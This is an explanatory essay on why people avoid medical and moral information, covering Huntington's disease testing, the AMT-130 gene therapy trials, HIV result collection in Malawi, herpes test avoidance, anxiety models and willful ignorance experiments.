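Economists usually describe the test as perfectly predictive, which is nearly true. According to *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025), people with 40 or more repeats will develop the disease if they live long enough, and people with fewer than 36 will not. Results from 36 to 39 are ambiguous. About half of people with 39 repeats and about 30 percent of those with 38 have symptoms by the age of 70. The test can also only roughly predict when symptoms will start, because the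 number of repeats accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the variation in age at onset.

Hensman Moss and colleagues report that more than 75 percent of people at risk choose not to take the test before symptoms appear. In Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington’s Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019), the psychiatrist Karen Anderson estimates that only 10 to 15 percent of people who know they are at risk have taken the test since 1993, and says that this share has hardly changed. When researchers found the gene, they expected many people to want the test simply to end the uncertainty.

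Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by one person who described the uncertainty as a "dark rain cloud" and wanted to plan a career and travel. Another is by a 39-year-old man who saw no point in testing for an incurable disease until he and his partner wanted children. He then learned that he carried the expansion, and the couple turned to IVF with genetic testing of the embryos. He put off the test for two years and took it when the result could change a decision, much as an agent that valued information only as a means would.

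### Beliefs and behavior in the PHAROS study

The best data on people who decline the test come from PHAROS, the Prospective Huntington At Risk Observational Study. It began in 1999 and enrolled 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who had a parent or other close relative with the disease and had not taken the test. About every nine months, participants answered questions about their lives and beliefs, and an investigator examined them for signs of the disease. They also gave blood for research, but neither they nor the investigators saw the individual results.

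Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) analyzed the PHAROS data in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*. Over ten years, about 7 percent of participants took the test on their own initiative, and about 5 percent did so before showing any signs of the disease. PHAROS excluded anyone who had already been tested, which might have left an unusually reluctant group, but the testing rates were similar to those among at-risk people generally.

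Participants were more likely to get tested as signs of the disease appeared. Testing was most common among those whom investigators rated as almost certainly ill, and it often followed a worsening of symptoms. Testing did not become more common as people grew older without symptoms, even though their risk of carrying the expansion falls from 49 percent in the late twenties to about 4 percent in the late fifties.

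At each visit, participants also estimated their own chance of carrying the expansion. Those with few symptoms put it at about 40 percent on average, when the true figure was about 50. As symptoms worsened, the true figure approached 100 percent, but the average estimate rose only to a little over 50. Among untested people whose signs made the investigator at least 99 percent confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52 percent, and 11 percent said there was no chance they carried the expansion.

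Oster and colleagues then compared participants' behavior. In a given year, those who were certain from a test or symptoms that they carried the expansion were about 5 percentage points more likely to retire, and about 16 points more likely to report a major financial change, than those who were certain they did not carry it. They were also more likely to divorce, to change their recreation and, in a very small sample, to have a pregnancy. On all five measures, participants who were unsure behaved like those who were certain they did not carry the expansion.

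Even untested people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90 percent behaved largely like people who knew they were clear. Averaged over the five behaviors, they were only 1.9 percentage points more likely to make a change, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who were certain they carried the expansion were 10.2 points more likely to make a change than those who knew they were clear. Retirement was a partial exception, because the untested people with the most symptoms retired somewhat more often than those who were clear.

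### Optimal expectations

To explain these results, Oster and colleagues adapted a model from Brunnermeier and Parker's *Optimal Expectations* (2005). In that model, people hold the beliefs that best balance the pleasure of anticipation against the harm from worse decisions. A little optimism usually leaves them better off, because a small departure from the best possible decision does almost no harm, while even slightly more optimistic beliefs make the future more pleasant to think about.

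In Oster and colleagues' version of the model, a woman at risk goes through three periods. In the first, she decides whether to take the test. In the second, she plans her life and enjoys or dreads the future she expects. In the third, she learns whether she is ill and whether her plans suit her health. Her total utility is the utility she gets in the third period plus a fraction of the utility she expected in the second. That fraction, the anticipation weight, is between 0 and 1.

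A person at risk who takes the test has to believe the result. Without the test, she can believe whatever makes her total utility highest, but her plans must fit her belief, so she cannot tell herself that she is healthy while preparing for illness.

Suppose her risk is 50 percent and her final payoffs are as follows.

| | Planned for health | Planned for illness |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 6 |
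| Ill | 0 | 4 |

If she takes the test, she always makes the right plan. Half the time she expects 10 and gets 10, and half the time she expects 4 and gets 4, so her anticipation and her outcome both average 7.

Without the test, she can convince herself that she is healthy. She then plans for health and looks forward to 10, but her outcome averages 5 because she has an even chance of getting 10 or 0. If she stayed untested but accepted that her risk is 50 percent, either plan would be worth 5 on average, and she would expect only 5.

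| | Anticipation | Outcome | Total at weight 0.5 | Total at weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 7 | 7 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| No test, believes she is healthy | 10 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| No test, believes the true risk | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 9 |

She takes the test at a weight of 0.5, but at 0.8 she declines it and believes that she is healthy. The two choices are equally good at two-thirds. The test always improves her outcome by 2 units, which is its instrumental value, but she declines the test when the loss of pleasant anticipation matters more.

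The last row of the table shows that her refusal depends on a false belief, since she would take the test at any anticipation weight if she had to believe the true risk. This agrees with Eliaz and Spiegler's proof, because her feelings here are linear in her beliefs. The optimal expectations model drops the assumption of correct updating, as Eliaz and Spiegler favored doing.

The model also departs from Good's proof, in which someone who makes a free observation can still do anything she could have done without it. A woman who has learned that she carries the expansion can still plan for a healthy life, but she has lost the option of enjoying the belief that she is healthy.

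The model also implies that people at higher risk are more likely to get tested. At an anticipation weight of 0.5, the test is worth 0.5 units to her when her risk is 50 percent and 0.8 units when it is 80 percent, because the higher her risk, the more likely she is to have planned for the wrong future if she stays untested and optimistic. If the trouble of getting tested amounts to 0.6 units, she declines at first but gets tested once symptoms appear. At a weight of 0.8, she declines at every level of risk.

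Many people take the test after they accept that they are ill. In PHAROS, 30 percent of participants with acknowledged symptoms had taken it, and in another study, COHORT, 75 percent of people who noticed symptoms before being tested later took the test. Oster and colleagues explain this by assuming a small benefit from having proof, for example to support a disability claim. A person who no longer has hope to preserve by avoiding the test may want the proof, although the test now tells her less than it would have before.

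It is less clear who chooses the beliefs. The woman must know in the first period that her risk is 50 percent in order to weigh the benefits of staying ignorant, yet in the second she believes it is zero. Oster and colleagues say that people need not choose their beliefs consciously and may overlook signs that would contradict what they want to believe. Brunnermeier and Parker likewise say that their model can be read as a single choice of priors, which a person then updates by the usual rules. On either reading, declining the test can be best for the woman by the model's standard even though her belief is false.

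The model also overstates how optimistic people are. It predicts that anyone with a 50 percent risk who declines the test will believe she is certainly healthy, but PHAROS participants with few symptoms put their risk at about 40 percent. Their behavior fits the model better than their stated beliefs do. Oster and colleagues acknowledge that a related theory of wishful thinking fits most of their data about equally well.

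### Costs and lopsided mistakes

A person with no belief-based utility could also decline the test if it cost too much. The laboratory fee was about $200 to $300, and perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centers required. Insurance would cover it, but many people paid for the test themselves, probably to keep the result private. Only 20 percent of PHAROS participants called the cost an important reason for not testing, and 8 percent said the same of the time it took, while 60 percent said they preferred to live with uncertainty.

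Another possibility is that planning for illness and staying healthy is much worse than planning for health and falling ill. Retiring at 45 unnecessarily, for instance, might be worse than working for too long. People would then sensibly plan for health even at a high risk. But to explain why people at 90 percent risk still do so, the first mistake would have to be at least nine times as bad as the second, because it is one-ninth as likely.

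Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the general public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and asked the same about having children. Answers to both questions were split almost evenly, which gives no sign of such a lopsided preference. But the researchers did not ask how strongly people felt, and the respondents were not at risk of Huntington's disease. Lopsided losses would also not explain why people with obvious symptoms say their risk is about even.

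### How the disease affects awareness

Brain damage may explain some of those beliefs. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that the disease itself can stop people from noticing that they are ill. This lack of awareness, called anosognosia, differs from denial because it results from damage to specific brain regions, including some that Huntington's disease affects.

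Klinowski and Paulsen cite studies in which patients overrated their own abilities but accurately rated the same abilities in other people. In another study, researchers followed people who knew they carried the expansion but had not yet been diagnosed. Half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of the symptoms when they began. The unaware patients were also less likely to report depression, as one would expect if not knowing spared them distress, whatever the cause of their unawareness.

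Two features of the PHAROS data fit this explanation better than the optimal expectations model. Average estimates of risk hardly rose as symptoms worsened, although in the model people should become much less optimistic once their risk is high enough. The share of people who said they had no risk at all was highest among those with the most visible symptoms, although in the model that share can never increase with risk.

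The 52 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence of wishful thinking than it first appears, because it comes from the participants most likely to have the disease, and so most likely to have damage that affected their judgment. Oster and colleagues considered whether mental symptoms might have confused people, and replied that confusion would not consistently make them too optimistic. Anosognosia, however, would consistently have that effect.

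But impaired awareness explains much less about why people decline the test. About half of the people born to an affected parent do not carry the expansion and cannot have this damage, and most people who decline have no symptoms at the time. Participants with no motor symptoms made the same life choices as people who knew they did not carry the expansion. Brain damage probably accounts for much of the extreme optimism among people who are already ill, but there must be another explanation for why healthy people decline the test.

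The two accounts also differ on what happens after a test. Under optimal expectations, a person who gets a positive result has to believe it and plan accordingly. Klinowski and Paulsen argue that impaired awareness may persist, and cite the studies of known carriers. Those studies show that people who know they carry the expansion can fail to notice symptoms, which is not the same as disbelieving the result.

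### The reasons people give

Anderson, Eberly and colleagues (2019), in *The choice not to undergo genetic testing for Huntington disease*, examined the reasons 733 participants in the PHAROS study gave at enrollment for not taking the test. The two main reasons, each cited by 66 percent, were that there was no effective treatment or cure and that they could not undo the knowledge. About 60 percent said they were not concerned about the length or burden of the testing process.

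Because Huntington's disease has no cure, people have reason to expect little practical benefit from the test. This helps explain why even a moderate fear of the result would be enough to make someone decline, though it doesn't explain why anyone would object to a free result. The concern that knowledge can't be undone closely matches the model's assumption that a tested person can no longer choose what to believe.

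Declining the test might also reflect ordinary caution about an irreversible step, since a person can still test later but can't unlearn the result. But this caution makes sense only if knowing could do harm, because someone who expected the result to help, or at worst make no difference, would have no reason to preserve the option of not knowing.

Test results can do harm. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty* (Mariano Juárez, 2025), a review of research on people who learn their genetic status, finds that a diagnosis before symptoms may lead to grief over the future, a disrupted sense of identity and constant watching for signs of the disease. People who do not know their status may suffer in the same way. *A Scoping Review of the Lived Experiences of Individuals With Huntington's Disease* describes severe anxiety, insomnia and watchfulness for symptoms among young people at risk.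 These young people are not enjoying a belief that they are healthy, and the test might bring them relief whatever the result.

The reasons were similar among people who had applied for the test. The paper *1993–2014* describes two decades of testing at the University of Genoa, where 120 applicants answered a questionnaire. Their main reason for testing was the need to know, and their main reason against it was the difficulty of accepting a bad result. Fifty of them did not complete the process, and only two mentioned its complexity as a possible reason for not taking the test.

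Many people also fear what insurers would do with a positive result. Quest Diagnostics' *testing for an incurable disease* explains that US laws against genetic discrimination apply to health insurance but not to life insurance or long-term care policies. British insurers may ask for the result of a predictive test only when someone wants more than £500,000 of cover, according to *Huntington's disease*, a primer for hospital doctors.

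Avoiding insurance discrimination is a strategic reason to decline the test, and an agent without feelings could share it. Good's proof assumes that nobody will treat a person differently for having the information, but an insurer that can demand the result will. However, some young adults in the scoping review took the test partly to settle their concerns about insurance.

Fear of losing health coverage seems to explain only a small part of the refusals. Canada's national health and disability plans remove much of the risk of losing coverage after a positive result, yet Oster and colleagues found that only about 7 percent of Canadian participants took the test before they had symptoms, compared with 5 percent of Americans. The comparison is rough, because national health coverage does not protect a person's life insurance and the countries differ in other ways. Fear of insurers also would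 not explain why untested people make plans as if they were healthy.

### AMT-130 as a test of the theory

Two-thirds of the participants in Anderson and colleagues' study said that the lack of a treatment mattered to their decision. If a treatment arrives, researchers will be able to see whether it changes that decision. The history of the test is a reason for doubt, because far more people say they would take a hypothetical test than go on to take a real one.

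The example of the woman at 50 percent risk shows why a treatment could matter even to someone who cares a great deal about pleasant anticipation. Suppose a treatment available only after a positive test raises the payoff for being ill and having planned for it from 4 to 7. Testing is then worth 8.5 in outcomes and 8.5 in anticipation. With anticipation weighted at 0.8, the total value of testing rises from 12.6 to 15.3, while untested optimism is still worth 13, so she takes the test. The treatment makes the result more useful and bad news less bad. Raising the payoff to only 4.5 would be just enough to change her mind.

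The treatment closest to approval is AMT-130, a gene therapy from the company uniQure. Surgeons use a harmless virus to deliver genetic material into the brain, where it reduces production of the huntingtin protein. uniQure (2026) describes two small trials. The American trial randomly assigned 26 people to a low dose, a high dose or sham surgery, and the European trial gave the therapy to all 13 participants. Because the disease progresses slowly, the company later compared treated patients with similar untreated people from Enroll-HD, a long-running observational study.

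In September 2025, uniQure announced that the high dose had slowed the disease by about 75 percent over three years, according to the Huntington's Disease Association's *A glimmer of hope in the treatment of Huntington's disease*. The estimate was based on 12 high-dose patients, scored on a scale that combines movement, thinking and daily functioning. By September 2026, three more had reached the three-year mark, and the estimate for all 15 was 80 percent.

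The four-year results, which uniQure (2026) released the same day as that updated estimate, were less clear. Among the 12 high-dose patients followed for four years, the estimated slowing on the combined scale was 44 percent, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.144). The estimated slowing on a separate measure of people's ability to work, do chores and look after themselves was 61 percent (p = 0.008). The company lost about a billion dollars in market value that day, as Bell (2026) reported in *UniQure tumbles with latest data for Huntington's gene therapy*.

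uniQure attributes the weaker result to the comparison group. By the fourth year, 53 percent of the data on untreated patients were missing, and those who had dropped out had been declining faster than those who stayed. The remaining patients would therefore make untreated disease look milder than it is. With an older version of the comparison data, the estimate rose to 54 percent and became significant, but the company ran that analysis after seeing the main result.

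With so few patients, chance can also shift the estimates substantially. The low-dose group declined by 1.94 points on the combined scale over four years, more than the 1.61 points for the untreated people matched to the high-dose group. uniQure interprets the difference between the two doses as a sign that the drug works. It may be, but patients given a low dose of an effective drug would not be expected to do worse than untreated people. The groups may have differed from the start. *AMT-130 at Four Years*, an analysis on HDBuzz, a news site that scientists write for affected families, calls the data positive overall but advises caution about the 44 percent figure.

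The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also changed its position. ICER's *Ifezuntrigene Inilparvovec (AMT-130) for Huntington’s Disease* (2026), a planning document from an American institute that assesses the value of treatments, recounts that the agency told uniQure in November 2025 that a comparison with patients outside the trial would not be enough. In June 2026, after a change of leadership, the FDA agreed to consider the three-year data. uniQure applied for approval in the United States and Britain that September.

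The FDA aims to decide on the gene therapy AMT-130 by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. It could approve the therapy, ask for more information or decide that the evidence is too weak. uniQure is preparing a three-year trial with about 200 participants, a third of whom will receive standard care.

Even approval might at first give people little extra reason to test. The trials enrolled patients in the early stages of the disease, and ICER is assessing the therapy only for adults with early symptoms. Someone without symptoms could decline the test, wait, and seek treatment if symptoms came. Knowing in advance could still help, because many people do not notice their first symptoms, and a known carrier can have regular examinations to look for them. A treatment that worked before symptoms began would give people a much stronger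 reason to test.

No published figures show whether testing has increased since September 2025. Hensman Moss and colleagues' review appeared that December, but its estimate of about 20 predictive tests a year per million people in Britain is based on earlier data. In Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntington's breakthrough*, an executive at a gene-sequencing company predicts that the therapy could give people a reason to seek testing, but he offers no data.

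An increase in testing would not by itself show that optimal expectations is the right model, because people who cared only about practical benefits would also be more likely to get tested once a positive result gave them access to treatment. If many people still declined after an effective treatment became available to those without symptoms, that would be better evidence that they were protecting a belief, because the lack of treatment could no longer explain their choice.

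## Tests for HIV, herpes and cancer risk, where a result can be acted on

A person who learns that she has HIV or herpes can protect her partners, and someone at high risk of cancer can have regular screening. These results are easier to act on than a positive test for Huntington's disease, yet many people never get them. Some are avoiding the information, while others live too far from a clinic, cannot spare the time or keep putting it off. Golman and colleagues count people as avoiding information only if they would decline it even when it was free and easy to get.

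When asked why they didn't collect their test results, only a minority of people cite fear. Golman and colleagues describe a 2004 survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of HIV. Of those who had taken a test, 18 percent never went back for the result, and 23 percent of this group, or about 4 percent of everyone tested, said they were afraid of it. But people may not admit to fear or even recognize it, so experiments that change the cost of finding out are more useful.

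### Collecting HIV results in Malawi

In 2004, nurses went door to door in about 120 villages in rural Malawi and offered free tests for HIV and three other sexually transmitted infections. Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, randomly varied the reward for collecting results and the distance people had to travel to get them.

The HIV test required only a mouth swab, and 91 percent of people accepted it. Each then drew a token from a bag that determined whether they got vouchers, worth up to $3 in total. The average total was about a day's wage, and 22 percent of people got no voucher. Two to four months later, people could get their results at tents in randomly chosen places, on average two kilometers from their homes. They could cash a voucher only after hearing a result.

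Without a voucher, 34 percent of people collected their HIV results. Offering a voucher raised attendance by 43 percentage points. Even the smallest vouchers, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, doubled attendance, and each further dollar added about 9 points. People who lived more than 1.5 kilometers away were about 4 points less likely to come. At several tents more than nine kilometers from the villages, nobody came for days, and the team had to move the tents.

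Such small payments could not have overcome much fear. Suppose that, measured in money, a result has a practical value of v to one woman, the distress of hearing it is d, and the time and effort of the trip are c. Without a voucher, she stays at home if v is less than c + d. She is avoiding the information only if v is less than d, because then she would refuse it even if someone brought it to her door. If a 10-cent voucher changes her mind, d can exceed v by at most 10 cents minus c. So if c is 10 cents or more, she was not avoiding the result, and if c is less, she was at most slightly reluctant to hear it.

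Thornton concludes that psychological barriers, if they exist at all, are easy to overcome with small rewards. An interviewer overheard one woman who had drawn a reward of zero say that she had not gone for her result because there was nothing there for her. Thornton notes that only about 65 percent of people tested at African clinics returned for their results, but nearly everyone stayed for them when a rapid test made them available on the spot.

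Besides paying for the walk, the vouchers may have given people an excuse to be seen at the tent, since neighbors might take a visit as a sign of risky sex. In Balaka, a mostly Muslim district where women may have been less free to travel, women were less likely than men to attend without a voucher, but vouchers closed the gap. If the vouchers worked as an excuse, their value in cents does not measure the fear or shame they helped people overcome.

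About a fifth of the people with vouchers still did not come. Some may have been avoiding their results, though in two of the three districts the tents opened during the busy planting season. Those with HIV were about 5 percentage points less likely to attend than those without it, possibly because they suspected the result or were too ill to travel. Attendance did not depend on how likely people thought they were to be infected, or on whether they expected treatment to become available.

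### What people did with their results

Two months later, interviewers visited 1,524 of the participants, gave them about 30 cents each and offered them condoms at half the usual subsidized price. Because vouchers and walking distances had been assigned at random, Thornton could estimate the effect of knowing one's status separately from differences between people who choose to find out and people who don't. Sexually active people with HIV who had learned their status were three times more likely to buy condoms than those who had not, but they bought only about two more condoms on average. Learning that one did not have HIV had no detectable effect on purchases.

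About 94 percent of the people tested did not have HIV, so for most of them the result had little practical value by this measure. A person who expects to do nothing differently has little reason to walk two kilometers, so this many people could have stayed at home even if nobody feared the result.

Learning the result may have harmed people who did have HIV. Drugs that suppress the virus were not yet available in the area. *Surviving Bad News* (Ciancio, Kämpfen and colleagues, 2025) followed up the same participants. Six years after the experiment, people with HIV who had learned their status were 23 percentage points less likely to be alive than those who had not, and the effect persisted after 15 years. Those who knew their status were also more anxious, took more risks with their health and gave less weight to the future.

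This estimate depends on fewer than 200 people with HIV. Ciancio and colleagues used only the random vouchers to estimate the effect at six years and got 29 points, with a margin of error from about 7 to 52. They still found an effect under a range of assumptions about the few people they could not trace.

In Good's proof, free information cannot, on average, make an agent's choices worse by the agent's own standards. If despair led these people to neglect their health, the information changed how they valued the future as well as what they knew. Someone who foresaw this would have had good reason to avoid the tent. But people who expected treatment to arrive were no more likely to attend than people who didn't expect it, so there is little sign that many stayed away for this reason.

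### Paying to avoid a herpes test

A person can miss a test because they are afraid, forget, or don't want to walk far. Paying to avoid a test is a deliberate choice, which rules out most explanations other than fear. Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, gave 194 young adults that choice for two incurable herpes viruses. HSV-1 usually causes cold sores and HSV-2 usually causes genital herpes, which 93 percent of participants considered worse.

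WGBH's *Why we think ignorance is bliss even when it hurts our health* (2014) describes how the researchers drew everyone's blood so that a fear of needles could not affect the choice to be tested. Anyone who declined testing had to pour their blood down the sink. The results were confidential, and refusing a test meant giving up $10.

Golman and colleagues report that 5 percent gave up the money to avoid the HSV-1 result and 16 percent to avoid the HSV-2 result. These figures appear to come from the half of the sample who did the herpes experiment before a separate lottery experiment, which would make them about 5 and 15 people. In the full sample, the shares were nearly 7 and nearly 12 percent, according to Ganguly and Tasoff's online appendix. Both sets of figures show people refusing the more feared HSV-2 test more often, but the often-quoted ratio of three to one falls to less than two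 to one in the full sample.

More people paid to be tested than paid to avoid it. In the full sample, 23 percent gave up $10 to have the HSV-1 test and 25 percent to have the HSV-2 test.

Ten dollars was perhaps an hour's pay for these participants. In relative terms, this was close to the smallest Malawian vouchers, which persuaded many people to collect their results when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The two experiments suggest that a minority of people object to the information itself, and that counting everyone who misses a result would greatly overstate the size of that minority.

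Ganguly and Tasoff also asked participants whether they would like to know if they had either virus. Of the 17 percent who said no, nearly two-thirds expected a positive result to cause unnecessary stress or anxiety. A third worried that other people would find out, and a third did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone. So although distance and inconvenience can't explain why people paid to avoid a test, strategic reasons like these last two might.

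It is unclear why 15 of the 25 people who had given up money to avoid a test nevertheless said they would like to know whether they had herpes. Some may have objected to only one of the two tests, or given the answer that sounded more responsible. Others may have misunderstood the choices, in which case the true share of avoiders is even smaller.

### Two models of anxiety

Golman and colleagues describe two models in which a person may refuse a useful medical test out of anxiety. In one, by Caplin and Leahy (2001), people's well-being depends on their psychological state, including their beliefs about what may happen to them. A test can show that a woman is ill but not how the illness will develop, which exposes her to a long period of worry that she cannot end. She may prefer not to have such incomplete information.

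Kőszegi's model (2003) applies the idea to patients deciding whether to see a doctor. A diagnosis allows treatment, but the patient can no longer think of herself as healthy. The model predicts that people will be less willing to seek a diagnosis for more serious conditions, because they have more to fear from the answer. It also predicts that nobody will avoid a diagnosis for a condition they know is perfectly treatable.

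Both predictions can arise in a simplified example. A woman has a 10 percent chance of being ill and can get treatment only if she takes an accurate test. The illness does 10 units of harm if it is mild and 50 if it is grave. Her fear equals one-tenth of the square of the harm she expects, so it is a curved function of her beliefs, as in the earlier example of squared distress.

Suppose the illness is grave and treatment prevents half the harm. Without the test, she expects 5 units of harm and feels 2.5 units of fear. She has a one in ten chance of testing positive, in which case she expects 25 units of harm even with treatment and feels 62.5 units of fear. Her fear after the test therefore averages 6.25 units, 3.75 more than without it. Treatment prevents an average of 2.5 units of harm, since it saves her 25 units one time in ten. On average, the test leaves her 1.25 units worse off. The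 table gives her net gain from testing in each case.

| Harm that treatment prevents | Mild illness | Grave illness |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | −22.5 |
| Half | 0.35 | −1.25 |
| All | 1.1 | 7.5 |

When treatment prevents half the harm, she takes the test for the mild illness and refuses the one for the grave illness. When treatment is perfect, she takes both tests and has more reason to take the one for the grave illness. If there is no treatment, she refuses both, but a payment worth 1 unit would persuade her to take only the test for the mild illness. Similarly, in the herpes experiment, $10 was enough to get some people to accept the HSV-1 test but not the HSV-2 test.

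However, participants in Ganguly and Tasoff's study also attached more stigma to HSV-2 than to HSV-1, so some may have refused the HSV-2 test out of shame rather than because of the disease's severity. In another of their experiments, people decided when they would be tested for two invented diseases. They rated their fear of one at 6.1 out of 7 and of the other at 4.4, yet 15 percent would have avoided the test for the more frightening disease and 16 percent the test for the other. *Fantasy and Dread* reports that some individuals put off the test longer when the disease was worse, but overall the prediction about severity has only modest support.

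People may also be wrong about how bad news will affect them. Golman and colleagues cite research by Smith and others on patients who had undergone a colostomy or ileostomy, operations that reroute the bowel through the abdomen. Over six months, patients whose operation was permanent grew happier, until they were about as satisfied with life as the general population, while those whose operation might be reversed became less happy. Someone who refuses a test to avoid lasting misery may therefore find uncertainty harder to adapt to than bad news. In Malawi, though, the people who learned they had an untreatable infection did not seem to benefit from certainty.

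### Whether higher risk makes people avoid tests

Eliaz and Spiegler's objection applies to both models. Neither can describe a patient who prefers the more accurate test only when she is almost sure she is well, because in these models a person's feelings depend only on the belief she ends up with. If a woman puts her risk at 5 percent and an alarming result from an imperfect test raises it to 90 percent, she then feels exactly like someone who put her risk at 90 percent all along. If that second person would rather not have a definite answer, the first woman would rather not have one either. Before the test, she should therefore prefer one that leaves some uncertainty, even though she is confident that she is well.

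Practical benefits do not solve the problem, because treatment is worth more to people who are more likely to need it. If the woman in the table had a 90 percent chance of the grave illness, she would want the test when treatment prevented half the harm, because she would already expect most of the harm and the test could only help.

Golman and colleagues cite research finding that women who have seen a relative go through breast cancer are more likely to delay getting tested. They also cite a study in which people over 50 who worried more about cancer were more likely to avoid the doctor, especially if they thought they were likely to develop the disease.

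Other evidence does not show this pattern. In Malawi, people's estimates of their own risk did not predict whether they collected their results. In the herpes experiment, people who thought they were likely to have HSV-1 were, if anything, less likely to pay to avoid the test, though the evidence for this was weak. The objection is logically sound, but the behavior the models cannot explain may be less common than the breast cancer studies suggest.

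### The effect of treatment

The prediction about treatment has better support. In a 2004 study by Yaniv, Benador and Sagi, which Golman and colleagues summarize, people said whether they would take a genetic test for a disease. The scenarios varied in how common the disease was, how accurate the test was and whether a treatment existed. Depending on the scenario, 33 to 47 percent were willing to be tested when there was no treatment, compared with 80 to 93 percent when there was one.

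As with Huntington's disease, the effect of treatment does not specifically support the anxiety models, because an agent with no feelings about the result would respond the same way. A study by Ferrer and others, which Golman and colleagues also cite, distinguishes the two explanations better. People who expected to be devastated if they learned they had a high risk of a fatal disease were less interested in learning their risk, except when they believed they could reduce it. Such dread should make no difference to an agent that values information only for its use.

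Yaniv and his co-authors found that neither the accuracy of the test nor the frequency of the disease made a difference. In Kőszegi's model, patients who decide to be tested want the most accurate result available. Golman and colleagues suggest that the effects may have canceled out, since a perfect test can end all worry or all hope, while an imperfect one leaves some of each. Alternatively, people's basic attitudes to testing may differ so much that these details matter little.

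All the answers in the 2004 study were hypothetical, and such answers vary widely between surveys. Nicholson's *The Popularity of Predictive Medical Testing* reports that 76 percent of 1,463 people in an American survey said they would take a test to predict Alzheimer's disease, arthritis, or breast or prostate cancer. The result would not have affected treatment, yet people were willing to pay $300 to $600 on average, according to Medical Xpress (2011). Experience with Huntington's disease suggests that far fewer would take a real test. The increase in interest when a treatment exists is more informative than the level of interest in either survey.

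### How common medical avoidance is

*Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) combined 92 studies and six sets of survey data, covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. It estimates that 30.3 percent of people avoid medical information or are likely to (95 percent confidence interval, 26.5 to 34.1 percent).

| Disease | Estimated rate of avoidance | 95% confidence interval |
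|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8–35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3–34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6–38.9% |
| Huntington's disease | 40.4% | 26.0–54.8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41.3% | 1.8–80.7% |

The rates follow the order one would expect if treatment reduces avoidance. Diabetes, which is manageable, has the lowest rate, and the two incurable brain diseases have the highest. But the intervals overlap, and the Alzheimer's estimate comes from only three studies. The studies also differed in whom they asked and what they counted, so the rates are hard to compare. The figure for Huntington's disease is far below the share of people at risk who decline the real test, perhaps because the analysis includes people's stated intentions.

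The overall rate probably exaggerates how many people avoid information in Golman and colleagues' sense. Offer and colleagues define avoidance as behavior designed to prevent or delay learning something, but they count anyone who refuses a test, stays away from doctors or fails to return for a result. By that measure, two-thirds of the Malawians without a voucher would be avoiders, although many of them would have come in for a few cents. The Max Planck Society's announcement, *One in three people avoid information about their own health*, states that one in three people do not want to know about serious illnesses, but it also quotes Ralph Hertwig, one of the researchers, calling a deliberate choice only "one possibility".

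Offer and colleagues also examined 19 possible predictors of avoidance, 16 of which were statistically significant. The strongest was perceived stigma, with a correlation of 0.36, though only three studies measured it. People were also more likely to avoid information if they felt overloaded by it (0.26), and less likely if they felt able to manage their health (−0.28) or trusted the medical system (−0.25). People with health insurance, a job, more education or a higher income avoided information slightly less. Gender, race and how threatened people felt by the disease made no difference on average.

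Several of these predictors suggest obstacles other than a dislike of the answer. A person who feels overloaded may be saving attention, and a person without insurance may be worried about the bill. Someone who fears stigma may mainly worry about how others would treat her. Anxiety, the central reason for avoidance in Caplin and Leahy's and Kőszegi's models, had a correlation with avoidance of only 0.14, or about 2 percent of the variation. Correlations in individual studies ranged from −0.25 to 0.67, so anxiety seems to make some people avoid medical information and others look for it.

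## Choosing not to know how one's choices affect others

Some people in the herpes experiment preferred not to know whether they were infected because they did not want to feel responsible for infecting anyone. Avoiding information about how one's choices affect other people is called willful ignorance. For example, some shoppers don't ask how a clothing company treats its workers, and some people who eat meat don't want to hear about conditions on farms.

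A shopper who does not ask how her purchase affects others may be busy, or may doubt that she would get an honest answer. To rule out such reasons, researchers mostly study willful ignorance in a game played for a few dollars, in which players can learn how their choices affect others with one click.

### A game with hidden consequences

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked people to choose between two payments. Option A gave the chooser $6 and an anonymous stranger $1, and option B gave each of them $5. When choosers could see all four amounts, 74 percent took B, giving up $1 so that the stranger would get $4 more.

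Other participants played a version that hid the stranger's payments. They knew that A would pay them $6 and B would pay them $5, and that the two arrangements below were equally likely.

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | chooser $6, stranger $1 | chooser $6, stranger $5 |
| Option B | chooser $5, stranger $5 | chooser $5, stranger $1 |

Before choosing, a participant could click a button to find out which arrangement applied. Clicking was free, and the stranger would never learn whether the participant had done it.

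How much the click is worth to a chooser depends on how much she cares about the stranger. Suppose she values each dollar the stranger gets as much as s dollars of her own. When interests conflict, A is worth 6 + s to her and B is worth 5 + 5s, so she prefers B if s is more than 0.25. If she doesn't look, the stranger gets $3 on average whichever option she picks, so she should take A for the extra dollar however much she cares. That is worth 6 + 3s. If she looks and s is more than 0.25, she takes A half the time and B half the time, and the stranger always gets $5. That is worth 5.5 + 5s on average, so looking gains her 2s − 0.5. At s = 0.5, for example, the click is worth 50 cents.

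Anyone who gives up the dollar when the payments are visible should therefore want to look. Only the 26 percent who took A in the visible version have no use for the information, so at most 26 percent should fail to click.

Forty-four percent did not click. Larson and Capra (2009) present the results alongside those of their own replication in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*.

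| | Dana and colleagues | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Chose B when payments were visible | 74% | 78% |
| Did not look when payments were hidden | 44% | 53% |
| Chose B when payments were hidden and interests conflicted | 37% | 22% |
| Chose B after looking and finding a conflict | 75% | 40% |

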